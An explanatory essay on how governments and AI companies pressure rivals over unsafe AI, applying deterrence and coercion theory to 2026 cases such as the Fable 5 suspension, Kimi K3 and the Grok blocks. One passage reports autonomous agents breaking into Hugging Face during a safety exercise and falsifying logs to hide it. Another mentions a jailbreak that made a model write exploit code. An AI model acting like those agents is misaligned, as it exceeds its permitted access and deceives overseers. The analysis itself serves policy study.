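# How states and AI companies respond to a rival's unsafe AI deployment

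## The problem and the three kinds of response

The rival AI deployment problem is the question of what a state or company should do when it expects a rival to deploy a dangerous AI system. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, named the problem in 2022. In Belfield's version, an actor has highly convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and the actor fears for its own values or interests if that happens. Belfield asked how others should respond to the developer, a less familiar question than what the developer should do with such a system. The events of 2026 made the problem a practical one, mostly between the United States and China and among the companies that build the most capable models.

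Belfield defines deployment as use that affects the world materially, economically or politically, which covers much more than product launches. It includes letting a system out of a closed environment, acting on its recommendations, and even starting a training run (the long computation that produces a model) if the run will probably yield advanced AI. The broad definition makes sense because a company can do a great deal with a model it never sells. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, summarising a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, describes unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, that are significantly more capable than anything the public can use.

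The width also creates a difficulty. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) distinguishes between deterring the development of a future system, which she thinks faces serious obstacles, and deterring particular uses of an existing one. A state that wants to forbid a training run has to describe a system nobody has yet seen, and it needs a reliable sign that the rival is close to building it. Specific uses are easier to name, but a ban on them may come too late if the worry is that a system will escape control as soon as it exists.

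### Accepting, agreeing or coercing

Belfield sets out three responses. The first, acquiescence, means accepting that the rival will deploy, perhaps after some attempt at persuasion. It avoids a conflict but leaves the rival alone to decide how careful to be and what the system is for. Belfield expected most countries outside the great powers to acquiesce and thought the great powers were unlikely to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate a stronger claim, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. The historical record is more mixed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, although it could expect to lose that monopoly, and Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without a war between them. Companies can acquiesce as well. OpenAI's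 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building advanced AI first, and to start assisting it.

An agreement would settle, before anyone deploys, when and how the rivals may build advanced AI and what they may use it for. Belfield thought this the least bad of the three. Its main weakness is that each side must be able to check that the other is complying, which is hard when an AI project can sit inside data centres that also do many other things. The United States and China have agreed to much less so far. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the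 channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Coercion uses threats or limited harm to change what the rival chooses to do. It is attractive because one actor can do it without anyone's consent, but the rival may retaliate and both sides may escalate into a conflict that neither wanted.

*Deterrence* is coercion that aims to prevent an action the target has not yet taken. In the summer of 2026, for example, China's Commerce Ministry warned that it would take "all necessary measures" in response to US threats of sanctions on Chinese AI developers, which gave the US government a reason not to impose them. *Compellence* aims to make the target stop, undo or begin something, as when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to a model the company had released three days earlier. Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, writes that deterrence tries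 to preserve the status quo, while compellence tries to change it.

*Denial* takes away the target's means to act, regardless of what the target decides. US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are an example. *Punishment* penalizes the target for having acted. In July 2026, US officials threatened sanctions against Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, over how it had built its newest model. Those sanctions would be punishment, but a single measure can serve more than one purpose, and they might also deter other companies from doing the same.

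### How Belfield's assumptions have held up

To keep the problem clearly defined, Belfield assumed that advanced AI would arrive suddenly as a single system, that states would be in charge of it, that other states would care, and that they would know how far the rival had got. Events since then have supported some of these assumptions more than others.

Belfield doubted that one system would arrive suddenly, but assumed it because it showed the tensions more clearly. The record so far supports that doubt. Several companies have released capable models in a steady series, and the followers have stayed close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, matched the most advanced US models and in some cases outperformed them, according to Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*. Kimi K3 is also an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, modify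 and run on their own machines, so Moonshot could not recall it. When several developers are this close to one another, stopping one gains less time than Belfield's scenario implies.

A sudden jump is still possible. Anthropic described three futures for AI development in an essay summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* (June 2026). In one, AI systems fully automate their own development and progress accelerates sharply. Anthropic considered a plateau unlikely.

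The assumption that states are in charge is only partly right, because private companies build the systems. But the US government has shown that it can stop one within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the order reached the company at 5:21 in the afternoon of June 12. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5, the company's new public model, and from Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, available only to selected organisations. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban extended to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and that by late that evening the company was disabling both models for everyone. The week before Fable's release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30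 days before general release. These powers to inspect and block models fall short of running the projects. Lonergan notes that a government may need private firms as instruments of its deterrence or may find that they are its targets, and that in either role their aims may differ from the government's.

States are now clearly concerned about advanced AI. In 2022 Belfield wrote that almost no policymakers were. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). A day later China's internet regulator published guidance that lists loss of control as a core risk of AI. But a state can worry a great deal about a rival's AI without worrying much about safety in the engineer's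 sense. Chen's first concern was the threat to China's political security. When asked about new controls in July, Trump said that the United States did not want to restrict its companies so much that it came second to China.

The assumption that has held up worst is that actors know their rival's programme well. Kimi K3 set off a fall in US technology shares, which suggests that investors, at least, had not expected it, and after its release US officials and Moonshot were still disputing how the company had made it. Chinese intelligence faces the same difficulty with unreleased models at US companies. Governments also cannot count on knowing what happens inside their own countries' companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious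 incidents before either could notify the other. Belfield was aware of the weakness and gave precedents for error in both directions. The United States failed to foresee how soon the Soviet Union would have a nuclear bomb, and later wrongly believed that the Soviets led in missiles. An actor that underestimates its rival acquiesces without having chosen to, while one that overestimates it may start a confrontation over a system that does not exist.

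### What "unsafe" can mean

Belfield's actor simply fears the deployment. But before it can negotiate or threaten, it has to tell the rival what to do differently, which depends on what it thinks is wrong. People call AI systems unsafe for at least four reasons, which lead to different demands.

The developer may be unable to control the system. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A rival worried about this would want the developer to halt or contain the system, and to show that the containment works. Postponing the public launch would not address this risk, because these agents did their damage during an exercise.

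Other people may be able to misuse a system that its maker fully controls. This was the US government's stated worry about Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so a weakness in those safeguards was a natural reason to intervene. The dispute ended after Anthropic improved the safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, the government lifted its controls, and Fable returned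 on July 1. With an open-weight model, a demand for better safeguards has to come before release, because users who already have a copy don't need to accept a new filter.

A system that works as intended may also frighten others because it gives its owner too much power. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* describes officials in Beijing who see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and ask why Anthropic denies China access to it for normal purposes. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was already using Mythos for cyberattacks, although Chen did not allege that anyone had used it against China. Better safeguards don't address this complaint, and a more reliable model makes it worse. To resolve it, the rival would have to share access, or accept limits on how it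 uses the system and find a way to prove that it respects them. This can conflict with the remedy for misuse. When the US government barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos, it reduced the number of people who could abuse the models but gave other countries more reason to fear being shut out.

Lastly, the objection may be to how the developer built the system. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports the White House's allegation that Moonshot improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable to create Kimi K3. The allegation about Fable concerns *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For instance, a developer might ask Claude a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Moonshot denied distilling American models, and the head of Nvidia disagreed with the White House's account, according to Stan (2026),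 in *White House*. This objection leads to a demand that the developer stop copying and obey the export rules. Moonshot could meet that demand in full and still release a model that criminals find useful, and a company could train a very well-guarded model on smuggled chips.

Governments rarely separate these complaints. US officials describe distillation both as theft and as a way for China to build AI that threatens national security. A licence fee might settle the complaint about theft but wouldn't address the security threat, and Moonshot can't easily tell which complaint the US government would insist on resolving. Motives can be unclear in domestic cases too. Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models.

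### Who presses whom

Belfield wrote about confrontations between states. These remain the most dangerous kind, because each side can retaliate well beyond AI. The Business Times reports that Chinese officials planned no immediate action against US developers but were already preparing responses in case the United States acted first, including sanctions and adding developers to China's restricted-entity lists.

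A state has less direct power over a foreign company than over a domestic one. The US government could switch off Fable in an evening because Anthropic is subject to US law. It cannot order Moonshot to do anything, so it has to put pressure on the company by restricting its access to what it needs from abroad, such as chips and customers. It also has to expect the company's home government to respond. The Chinese Commerce Ministry issued its warning after US officials had threatened developers, and by then the dispute with one startup had become a dispute between the two states.

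Companies have fewer ways to act against one another than states do. They can refuse a rival access, or accuse it publicly, as Anthropic did with Moonshot. Anthropic also restricted Fable from helping users with work on the most advanced language models. The company cited the danger of accelerated AI development, but critics suspected that it did not want to help its competitors. The restriction would serve either purpose, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the motive was.

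A company can also urge its government to act against rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the United States to keep its restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) discusses the essay alongside an advisory that the FBI and two other US agencies had issued days earlier, accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, including Claude. The chip restrictions serve both Amodei's aims and Anthropic's commercial interest, and Chinese state media dismissed the essay as a plan for containment. Yet the essay also argued for a worldwide slowdown and said that this would require China's cooperation, so Amodei was asking for both denial of chips to China and an agreement with it. A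 company also can't count on its government to accept everything it proposes. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

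## When a threat works and how it is made believable

To coerce a rival, an actor has to make complying better for the rival than refusing. Whether it succeeds depends on the rival's estimates of four quantities. C is what the rival loses by complying, such as the revenue and influence a developer gives up by holding back a model. H is the harm the actor threatens, p is the chance that the rival suffers this harm if it refuses, and q is the chance that it suffers the harm even if it complies.

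A target that refuses expects to lose p × H. A target that complies loses C for certain and still expects to lose q × H. Complying is therefore the better choice when C + qH is less than pH, which rearranges to:

C < (p − q)H

Suppose a developer would lose 30 by complying and 100 if sanctioned, and thinks there is a 50% chance of sanctions if it refuses (p = 0.5). If it thinks there is a 10% chance of being sanctioned even if it complies, the right-hand side is (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 = 40, which is more than 30, so it complies. If it puts that chance at 30%, the right-hand side falls to 20 and it refuses, although the threat is as severe and believable as before.

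Assurance therefore matters as much as credibility. Lowering q by 0.1 helps the coercer exactly as much as raising p by 0.1. A harsher threat can make up for a poor assurance only up to a point. With q at 0.3, the sanctions would have to cost the developer more than 150 before it yielded. If p and q are equal, no threat is large enough, because the developer can expect the same punishment whether or not it complies.

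A threat can also fail because the target would lose too much by complying. In AI, that loss includes everything the target hoped to gain from the system. Lonergan points out that if states agree a capability would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there may be no effective way to dissuade them from developing it. The loss from complying would then exceed any harm the coercer is able or willing to inflict.

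### Why assurances are hard to give

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that q won't necessarily stay low, even though punishing a rival is usually expensive and a coercer that has got what it wanted has little reason to go ahead. The book describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. For example, a legislature might make sanctions automatic for any foreign developer that releases a certain kind of model. That could raise p from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the developer suspects that the legislature will find a reason to sanction it even if it complies, q might rise from 0.1 to 0.55. The difference between p and q then shrinks from 0.4 to 0.25, and the developer in the example, which used to yield, now refuses.

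Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after complying, drawn from past attempts to stop states from building nuclear weapons. The first is that the coercer has several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw that giving way on nuclear weapons would not free them from sanctions, because foreign governments also wanted an end to apartheid. The second is that several actors can punish, and satisfying one doesn't oblige the others to hold back. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had to consider what both the United States and Israel might do. The third is that complying can mean confessing, which gives the coercer new grounds for complaint. The United States and Britain privately showed Libya's government what they already knew about its nuclear purchases, so that it would lose less by admitting to them.

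Iraq is an example of failed assurance. It destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully accounted for them, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". On that view, q was close to 1, and refusing inspectors would bring no extra punishment.

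Pauly's cases include one in which a severe threat partly worked without an assurance. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But it gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest to activities that were easier to deny. Even an assurance that works can prove false later. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 US and British air power helped to overthrow its leader. Other governments may remember this when a great power promises to leave them alone.

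A good record also had an effect in an experiment. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, gave 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others read that it had gone back to press Vietnam for more. The first group was about 13% less willing to resist the demand, and took the threat no less seriously.

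The experiment also varied which side was stronger in the region. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its assurance less believable, as Pauly's dilemma predicts. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so greater strength still made people more willing to give in. This may not hold for a state whose threats everyone already believes, because extra strength adds little to p but can still increase q. The respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, and officials in a real one may reason differently.

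AI may make assurance even harder. Lonergan notes that if a state hands its response to automated systems, a rival may doubt that anyone could call off the attack. An automatic response could make p very high, but the target would need to trust the system to detect compliance and not attack.

### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Many demands that rivals make about AI are attempts at compellence, since they ask a developer to halt a training run, withdraw a model or stop copying a competitor. *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966) coined the term and argued that compellence is generally harder than deterrence. A demand to stop something already under way counts as compellence even if the coercer words it as a prohibition.

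Deterring and compelling differ mainly in who has to move first. To deter, a state can lay a minefield and wait, and the harm comes only if the enemy advances. To compel, it usually has to start imposing a harm and keep it up until the target gives in. The state must therefore choose a harm that it can itself bear for that long, which limits H. The target may also hope that the state will tire first, which lowers p.

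A compellent demand also needs details that a deterrent one can leave out. "Do not cross this line" applies indefinitely, and the line shows what is forbidden, but "Go back" leaves open how far and by when. The target can't comply if the deadline is too short, and has no need to comply if there is no deadline. Coercers often leave the date open to preserve their options.

Assurance is also harder for a compeller. A deterrer shows good faith every day that it leaves a well-behaved rival alone, but a compeller must promise that it won't demand more once the target gives in, and it can't demonstrate this in advance. Finally, giving in to a compeller is visible, and the resulting humiliation is part of C. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had deterred it from invading Western Europe, but it could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

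The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is Schelling's example of compellence done well. The United States knew exactly what it wanted, the Soviet Union could do it quickly, and both could tell more or less whether it had happened. The naval blockade also recovered some of the advantage of deterrence, because once the ships were in place, the next move was up to the Soviet captains, who could turn round.

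The bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 had few of these features. The US government may not have known how much control North Vietnam had over the insurgents in the South, or which kinds of help mattered most to them. It may have demanded a weaker insurgency and left North Vietnam to work out how to produce one. When a threat demands a result, the target can try and fail, or succeed by luck, so neither side can easily tell whether the target has complied.

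Schelling cautions against treating a government as one person, because persuading individuals may not be enough if they lack the authority to change policy. Similarly, AI company managers who suffer from sanctions may not be free to accept the demand, because their government may want them to refuse. The relevant C and H are therefore those of whoever makes the decision.

### How often such threats succeed

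The most direct evidence comes from Sechser (2011), *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, a dataset of 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another change the material status quo and threatened military force if it did not. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41.4%). Two studies of threats made to deter attacks on other countries found success rates of about 50% and 59%. These higher rates fit Schelling's view, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because the two kinds of threat arise in different circumstances.

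Surprisingly, stronger states succeeded less often. States that outspent their targets militarily succeeded in 36% of episodes, against 60% for those that spent less. Nuclear-armed states threatening non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes. Doubts about assurance could explain this, since a weaker state is less able to make further demands once the target gives in. But stronger states may also demand more, or make threats over harder issues.

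The larger difficulty is that leaders choose when to threaten, so the threats on record are not a fair sample of the threats they could have made. Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems* argues that the most effective sanctions never appear in the data, because the target gives in before anyone imposes them. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, concludes that once a challenger has begun to test a defender, the defender's threats tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. A challenger that goes ahead despite the defender's obvious commitment is likely to be unusually determined, and another warning will not stop it.

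An invented example shows how far this can distort a success rate. Suppose one state wants another to change course in 100 disputes. In 40 of them, the weaker state expects a threat and gives in before the stronger state makes one. In another 20, the stronger state judges the case hopeless and makes no threat. It makes threats in the remaining 40, and 16 of them work, a success rate of 40%. Yet it got its way in 56 of the 100 disputes, and if it had also made threats in the hopeless cases, its success rate would have dropped to 27%. A recorded rate near 40% is compatible with coercive power much greater than the rate suggests, or with threats that would mostly fail if leaders made them more freely.

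The 41% therefore describes the threats that leaders chose to make, and it can't be used as the probability that the next one will work. It may also overstate how often threats about AI would work. Sechser left out cases without a clearly stated demand, partly because a target might refuse only because it didn't understand what the other side wanted, and many demands about AI would be too unclear to include. The dataset also covers military threats between states, so it provides no direct evidence about chip controls or threats against a company.

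### What this means for demands about AI

The Cuban case suggests that a demand on an AI developer must name an action that the developer can take and that outsiders can check. The June order on Fable and Mythos did this fairly well, because it named the two models and Anthropic could comply the same night. A demand that a Chinese developer stop distilling American models does this much less well. Outsiders can't readily see what a developer trained on, and a developer that never distilled has nothing to stop. If a developer expects sanctions whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to change.

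Experience with deterring cyber operations offers some support for making narrow demands. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter rivals from developing and using malicious cyber tools in general, but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular contexts. For AI, this suggests that a demand such as "do not connect this system to weapons controls" is more likely to work than "do not build dangerous AI".

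A rival can approach even a precise limit in small steps. Schelling describes a child who is told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth punishing. AI developers can follow a similar pattern without planning to, because they normally release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. A coercer that would act against a sudden leap may find that no single release justifies a response. Setting a measurable threshold in advance helps, but the developer can then stop just below it, and the coercer has to say what it will do in that case.

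Visibility affects both sides of the calculation. Suppose a state promises to punish a rival if, and only if, its own intelligence agencies report a forbidden training run. Then p is the chance that the agencies detect a real run, and q is the chance that they report one that does not exist. If they catch 60% of real runs and raise a false alarm 20% of the time, p − q is 0.4, and the developer in the earlier example yields. If they catch 50% and raise a false alarm 30% of the time, p − q is 0.2, and the developer refuses. If they do no better than guessing, p equals q, and even an enormous threat fails. Better monitoring makes both the threat and the assurance more believable, so it is one of the few ways around Pauly's dilemma.

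A public AI launch is obvious, but outsiders can see few signs of internal use or training. Companies treat their models and data as trade secrets, and Lonergan adds that even supposedly open models often come without full information about how their developers built them. The methods for detecting large training runs matter most when the threatened response is sabotage or force, because a false alarm could then start a war.

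### When the release cannot be undone

Timing matters most for open-weight models. Anthropic could switch Fable off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't control other people's copies. It can stop hosting the files or withhold improvements, but it can't make the model unavailable, which is what the coercer most wants. Even a severe threat can't change that, so a threat meant to keep the model unavailable has to come before the developer publishes the weights.

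Pressure before an unsafe release can still deter it. Afterward, pressure can affect only what the developer, or others watching, do next. Schelling makes the same distinction about attacks. If an aggressor advances slowly, a defender whose warning failed can still resist and change the aggressor's mind, which isn't possible when the attack happens all at once. Reprisals can't undo a completed attack, but they can leave the aggressor with a net loss and so make repeating it less attractive.

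Punishing a developer for one release can therefore weaken the threat against its next. Suppose a government can impose at most 100 units of harm on a developer, and it permanently imposes 80 for a model already released. The developer will bear that 80 whether or not it publishes its next model. Only the remaining 20 depends on what it does, which is too little to outweigh the 30 it would lose by keeping the model closed. The government would do better to keep most of the penalty in reserve, or to promise to lift it if the developer keeps its next model closed. Sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 would face this problem. To influence the next release, they would need to specify what Moonshot should do differently and leave it better off for doing so. They might instead deter other developers, but those developers would also need to see that firms that comply avoid sanctions.

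A developer that expects a threat also has a reason to move quickly, because its rivals can't reverse the release once it has published a model's weights. A coercer concerned about open-weight releases therefore has to state its conditions well before a particular model is ready. But the earlier it does so, the less it will know about what that model can do.

### Signals that a bluffer would not send

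A target's estimate of p depends partly on whether it believes the coercer means what it says. Words alone are weak evidence, since a government can announce sanctions just as easily whether or not it intends to impose them. A costly signal is stronger evidence because it is a statement or act with drawbacks that a bluffing coercer would not accept. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of sending one.

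A leader can *tie hands* by arranging to suffer later if they back down from a threat. Fearon's main example is a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish the leader for abandoning. Suppose imposing sanctions would leave a government 30 worse off, mostly through lost trade. If the target refused its demand, the government would prefer to back down. But if it has publicly staked its reputation on the threat, and backing down would leave it 40 worse off, it will prefer to impose the sanctions. The government loses nothing by making the commitment if the target yields.

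A leader can also *sink costs*, which means spending resources at the outset. Suppose that stopping a release is worth 60 to a government that regards the model as a serious danger and 10 to one that only wants to look tough. Spending 20 on an effort that persuades the target is worthwhile for the first government but a loss for the second, so a government that spends the 20 shows that it regards the model as a serious danger. Moving troops is the standard military example. It can do more than signal, because it also puts the state in a better position to fight, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes.

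The evidence favours sunk costs over tied hands, though not decisively. In Sechser's data, compellent threats with a military show of force succeeded half the time, and those without one succeeded in 6 of 48 cases. The selection problem applies to this comparison too, since leaders probably mobilise troops over the issues they care about most. Democracies' threats succeeded 40% of the time, against 42% for other states, even though democracies should be better at tying their hands because voters can remove a leader who backs down. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue US presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970, and its results cast doubt on both kinds of signal.

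Public commitments also work better for threats than for assurances. Voters may punish a president for backing down from a threat, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish one for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. So a leader can easily raise p by speaking publicly, but has much more trouble lowering q.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extends the list to four and applies it to AI. Its example of tying hands is a public commitment to test and evaluate models, which would embarrass a company or government that failed to keep it. Its example of sunk costs is a large investment in testing facilities, since the money is spent whatever happens next.

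*Instalment costs* are ones that the sender will keep incurring. CSET's examples include tools that account for how data centres use their AI chips. An operator has to keep maintaining these tools and accepting scrutiny, so the signal gets stronger the longer it lasts, and rivals notice if it stops. The sender incurs *reducible costs* at the start but can recover them over time, depending on how it behaves. For example, a company might invest in models that are easier to interpret. This is expensive at first, but the company may recover the expense if it goes on to use those models where customers need to understand them.

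Most of these examples show that the sender will behave well, which matters more for reassuring a rival than for threatening one. The same four kinds of signal can also support a threat. A government could publicly commit to barring any developer that releases a model above a stated danger level, or pay for an enforcement office before it has anything to enforce. It could fund continuous monitoring of chip exports. It could also help its own firms find other suppliers, so that cutting off a rival would hurt them less. The firms would recover some of that expense if the new suppliers proved useful anyway.

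A signal also has to mean the same thing to its receivers as to its sender. CSET warns that companies may judge costs differently from governments, and that officials can misread a signal if they don't know the technology. AI may also change how much a given cost matters. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. A developer that would be deterred by a penalty this year could be willing to pay it once it expects to gain that wealth.

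### A warning that also helps the sender

The theory is harder to apply when an act benefits the sender in two ways. For example, Amodei argues for chip limits on safety grounds, but the limits would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. A listener should ask how likely Anthropic would be to make the safety argument if it did not believe in the danger.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious danger. A company that profits from warning about it might do so 90% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it is not. Its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 56%. If the warning would instead cost the company a lot of money, the company might give it 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. That warning should raise the estimate to about 86%. The self-interested warning is still evidence of danger, but it is weak, so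 the listener needs other grounds, such as test results that somebody else can repeat.

It also helps to judge each proposal in such statements separately. Amodei also proposed a worldwide slowdown, which is better evidence of sincere concern than the request for export controls because it would restrain Anthropic too. Still, asking for a slowdown sacrifices much less than slowing down alone. Keeping Mythos from general release looks more costly because Anthropic gives up sales, but outsiders can't see how many, and the restriction might also add to the model's reputation or save scarce computing capacity.

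### A threat that looks like containment

A public threat can show resolve and still fail to change the target's mind. If the US government accepts lost trade to sanction a Chinese developer, it shows that it is determined, but not what it wants to achieve. It might want safer models, or it might want to keep China behind regardless of safety. Chinese state media already read Amodei's essay as an effort to keep China behind. A target that takes this view will see the lost trade as confirmation, and will conclude that complying would mean giving up a model without ending the pressure.

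Publicity also makes it harder to give in. In the first example, the developer compared a compliance cost of 30 with an expected saving of 40. If being seen to submit to a foreign government adds another 15, the cost becomes 45 and the developer refuses, even though p and q have not changed. Schelling saw the same difficulty in Vietnam. Critics complained that President Johnson had not made the objectives of the bombing clear, but a demand explicit enough for any journalist to check would have been more humiliating to meet. A coercer can reduce this problem by being precise in private and saying little in public, but this weakens its commitment at home.

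Pauly's remedies apply directly to the suspicion of containment. A government could tie each sanction to a single demand, so that a developer that tightened its safeguards would have one sanction lifted even if a dispute over distillation continued. It could make sure that other agencies and legislators would not reimpose the penalty under another name. It could also show the developer its evidence privately, so that the developer could answer the accusation without having to guess how much its answer would reveal. Sunk costs fit this approach better than tied hands, because the target can see that the government has paid for monitoring and enforcement, and neither side has to make a public promise that would be hard to abandon later.

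## Economic pressure: blocking products and cutting off chips

Governments can put economic pressure on an AI developer through its customers or its suppliers. Blocking a product reduces the developer's revenue, and a government can lift the block the next day, so this method suits a demand that the developer change something. Cutting off chips makes the next model harder to build, whatever the developer agrees to. In January 2026, several governments blocked or investigated Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make the company change it. From July, the US government pressured Chinese developers, first by threatening sanctions and later by restricting the computing power they could rent.

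### Grok and the blocks of January 2026

Grok is both a separate service and an account on Musk's social network, X. In early January, people on X were asking it to undress real people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. At the peak, they made thousands of these requests an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) cites an analysis by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics of more than 20,000 Grok images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% appeared to show minors.

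Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on Monday, January 5, and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. That Friday, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that people could still use similar tools elsewhere, including on Grok's website.

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok the next day, citing a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Its communications ministry had already found that Grok had no adequate means of stopping users from turning photographs into pornography (VOI, *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*). Malaysia followed on January 11 because of what its regulator called repeated misuse, including images of women and minors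 (The Star, 2026, *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)*).

On January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks to British users and removed illegal images quickly enough. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a further investigation on January 26 into whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform and reported on them beforehand.

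X had made its main changes by then. On January 14 it stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also stopped people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

Malaysia lifted its block on January 23. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that officials had met X's representatives two days earlier and that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on February 1 after X sent a written commitment. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) lists the steps X said it had taken, including stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for handling incidents. The restoration was conditional,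 and Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who described X's plans as a basis for evaluation.

The governments used compellence to demand that the company make a product already in use safer, and Indonesia and Malaysia made access conditional on the change. Their assurances that compliance would restore access were also credible. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, once X had given the commitments they wanted.

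X gave way under combined pressure, so it's harder to say how much the blocks themselves achieved. X introduced its first restriction before any country had blocked Grok. It made the larger changes after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation, on the same day that California's attorney general announced his own investigation. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that three Democratic senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

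### What a product block can and cannot obtain

X could also comply at little loss, because it could switch a feature off in one country and leave it on elsewhere. Suppose Grok as a whole is worth 5 to its owner in one country, and the disputed feature is worth 1 there and 20 worldwide. If the country is certain to block Grok until the company complies and then lift the block, (p − q)H is 5. That is more than the 1 the company would lose by removing the feature in that country, but much less than the 20 it would lose by removing it everywhere, so it would remove the feature only in that country. X nevertheless removed the editing feature everywhere, perhaps because several governments were objecting at once or because the publicity was doing more damage than the feature was worth.

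Blocking an AI product in one country reduces harms that depend on users there, although people abroad can still make images of someone who lives in that country. Blocking would do little about an AI system that its developer can't control. If a system is likely to break into computers around the world, a country gains almost nothing by making it unavailable to its own citizens.

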